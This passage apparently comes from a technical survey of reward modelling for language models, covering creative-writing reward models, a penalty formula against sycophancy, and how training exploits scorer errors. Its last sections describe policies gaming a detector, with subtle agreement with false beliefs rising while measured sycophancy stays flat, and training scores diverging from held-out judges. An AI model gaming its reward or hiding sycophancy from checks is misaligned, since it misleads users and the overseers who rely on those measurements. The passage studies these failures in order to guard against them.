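The test was a separate set of 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters:

| Judge | Agreement with the screenwriters |
|---|---|
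| Trained reward model that explains its choice (32 billion parameters) | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Standard reward model of the same size | 54.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the advantage over the standard reward model is solid, but the advantage over Claude is less certain.

The researchers next used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer and had people compare its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. Readers preferred them to the SFT model's stories 72% of the time and to Gemini's 59% of the time, with some ties. The most informative comparison was with a second writer that differed only in being trained with the standard reward model. Readers preferred the first writer's stories 63% of the time, so the better reward model led to better stories. These human judgements are stronger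 evidence than DivPO's automatic scores because the reward model took no part in them.

An appendix to the same paper describes the preference data as machine annotations by models such as Gemini and Claude, combined with human judgements after filtering. It is unclear how many of the labels came from machines. If most did, the reward model learned largely those models' preferences, and its agreement with screenwriters would be more surprising. Either way, the reward reflects the preferences of a particular group, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A team would still need to measure diversity separately.

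*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has its reward model first write criteria for each prompt, such as atmosphere for a scary story and warmth for a greeting card. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 80.7% on LitBench, a collection of story preferences, up from 68.8% before training. The paper describes the 80.7% as agreement with commercial language models, and LitBench also supplied most of the reward model's training data, so the score isn't comparable with the 68.3% figure.

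Their full reward also shows that a developer's rule can outweigh the result of a comparison. A piece gains 2 points for winning a comparison and loses 2 for losing one, but writing an outline before a short piece subtracts 5. A short poem that wins with an outline therefore scores −3, lower than the −2 for one that loses without an outline. The rule may be sensible for greeting cards, but it reflects the developer's view of how to write, not readers' votes.

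### The smallest penalty that prevents a side effect

When training increases an unwanted behaviour, a developer can adjust the reward and leave the preference data alone. Shapira and colleagues looked for the least disruptive adjustment that stops a model from agreeing with users' false beliefs more often than the reference model does. The least disruptive adjustment is the one that keeps the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy the original reward would have produced. They found that it is a fixed penalty on agreement.

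Its size follows from the reweighting formula. As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of responses with and without the quality, which here is agreement. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. Subtracting $c$ from the reward of every agreeing response divides their weights by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the two effects cancel when $c = \beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$. The corrected reward is

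$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; \ln\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right) A(x,y)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

The same formula works for other yes-or-no qualities, and the correction can be small. In the earlier example, where training for confidence lowered accuracy from 60% to 53.6%, the average weight is 3.25 for wrong answers and 2.5 for correct ones. A penalty of $\beta \ln 1.3$, or $0.26\beta$, on wrong answers therefore keeps accuracy at 60%, while the reward for confidence is $1.39\beta$. The share of confident answers still rises to 85%, compared with 86% without the penalty.

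To apply the penalty, a team has to be able to measure:

- whether a prompt contains a false belief, since a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right,
- whether each response agrees with it, for every response that training scores, and
- the two average weights, which are hard to estimate when $\beta$ is small.

For factuality, the second requirement means having a claim checker fast enough to run during training. The penalty also only keeps the behaviour at the reference model's level, so if the SFT model already agrees with 40% of false beliefs, the corrected model will too.

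### When the new score becomes the target

Every repair in this section adds a score, and training then pushes the policy towards whatever that score gets wrong. This effect is easy to calculate for the agreement penalty. Suppose that a reference model agrees openly with a false belief 20% of the time, agrees in a subtler way another 20%, and corrects the user in the remaining 60%. Training triples the odds of each kind of agreement relative to a correction, but the detector recognises only the open kind. A penalty based on the detector keeps open agreement at 20%, but subtle agreement doubles to 40%. Measured sycophancy therefore stays the same, while the true rate rises from 40% to 60%.

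Real training runs show the same pattern. Ivison and colleagues trained their best model for three passes over the prompts instead of one and tested it along the way. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, kept rising, but its ability to follow formatting instructions peaked halfway through the first pass and its mathematical ability peaked at the end of that pass. GPT-4 had also labelled the preference data, so AlpacaEval was partly measuring how well the model had learned GPT-4's preferences. In a 2026 study of training on several objectives at once, an apparent gain in harmlessness reversed when it was scored with reward models that hadn't been used in training.

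A policy's score is partly real quality and partly scorer error, and training increases both. If the two vary equally and independently across responses, a one-point gain in the training score includes half a point of real improvement, which an independent scorer would detect on average. A reversal, in which the independent score falls, is worse because it suggests that the policy raised its training score through something that lowers other scorers' ratings. More training on the same reward would probably widen the gap.

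A held-out scorer is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the scorer used in training. Chen and colleagues used Llama models to check claims and judge answers during training, and the original VeriScore models and GPT-4o for the final evaluation, which guards against quirks of a particular model. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and search the web for them, so neither would detect a biography that misleads by omission. FLAME has a similar overlap, because its training reward and FActScore both measure the share of facts that retrieved text supports. Two reward models trained on the same preference data may share even more errors. At least one held-out measure should therefore use a different method, which will usually mean people checking sources for factuality and readers who know the genre for creativity.

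Using a test to choose settings can inflate its scores, just as training on it can. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and its evaluation has a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring combination will look about 2.8 points better than the average by luck alone. The team can use as many scores as it likes to choose settings and checkpoints, but the figure it reports should come from prompts and judges it didn't use for those choices.
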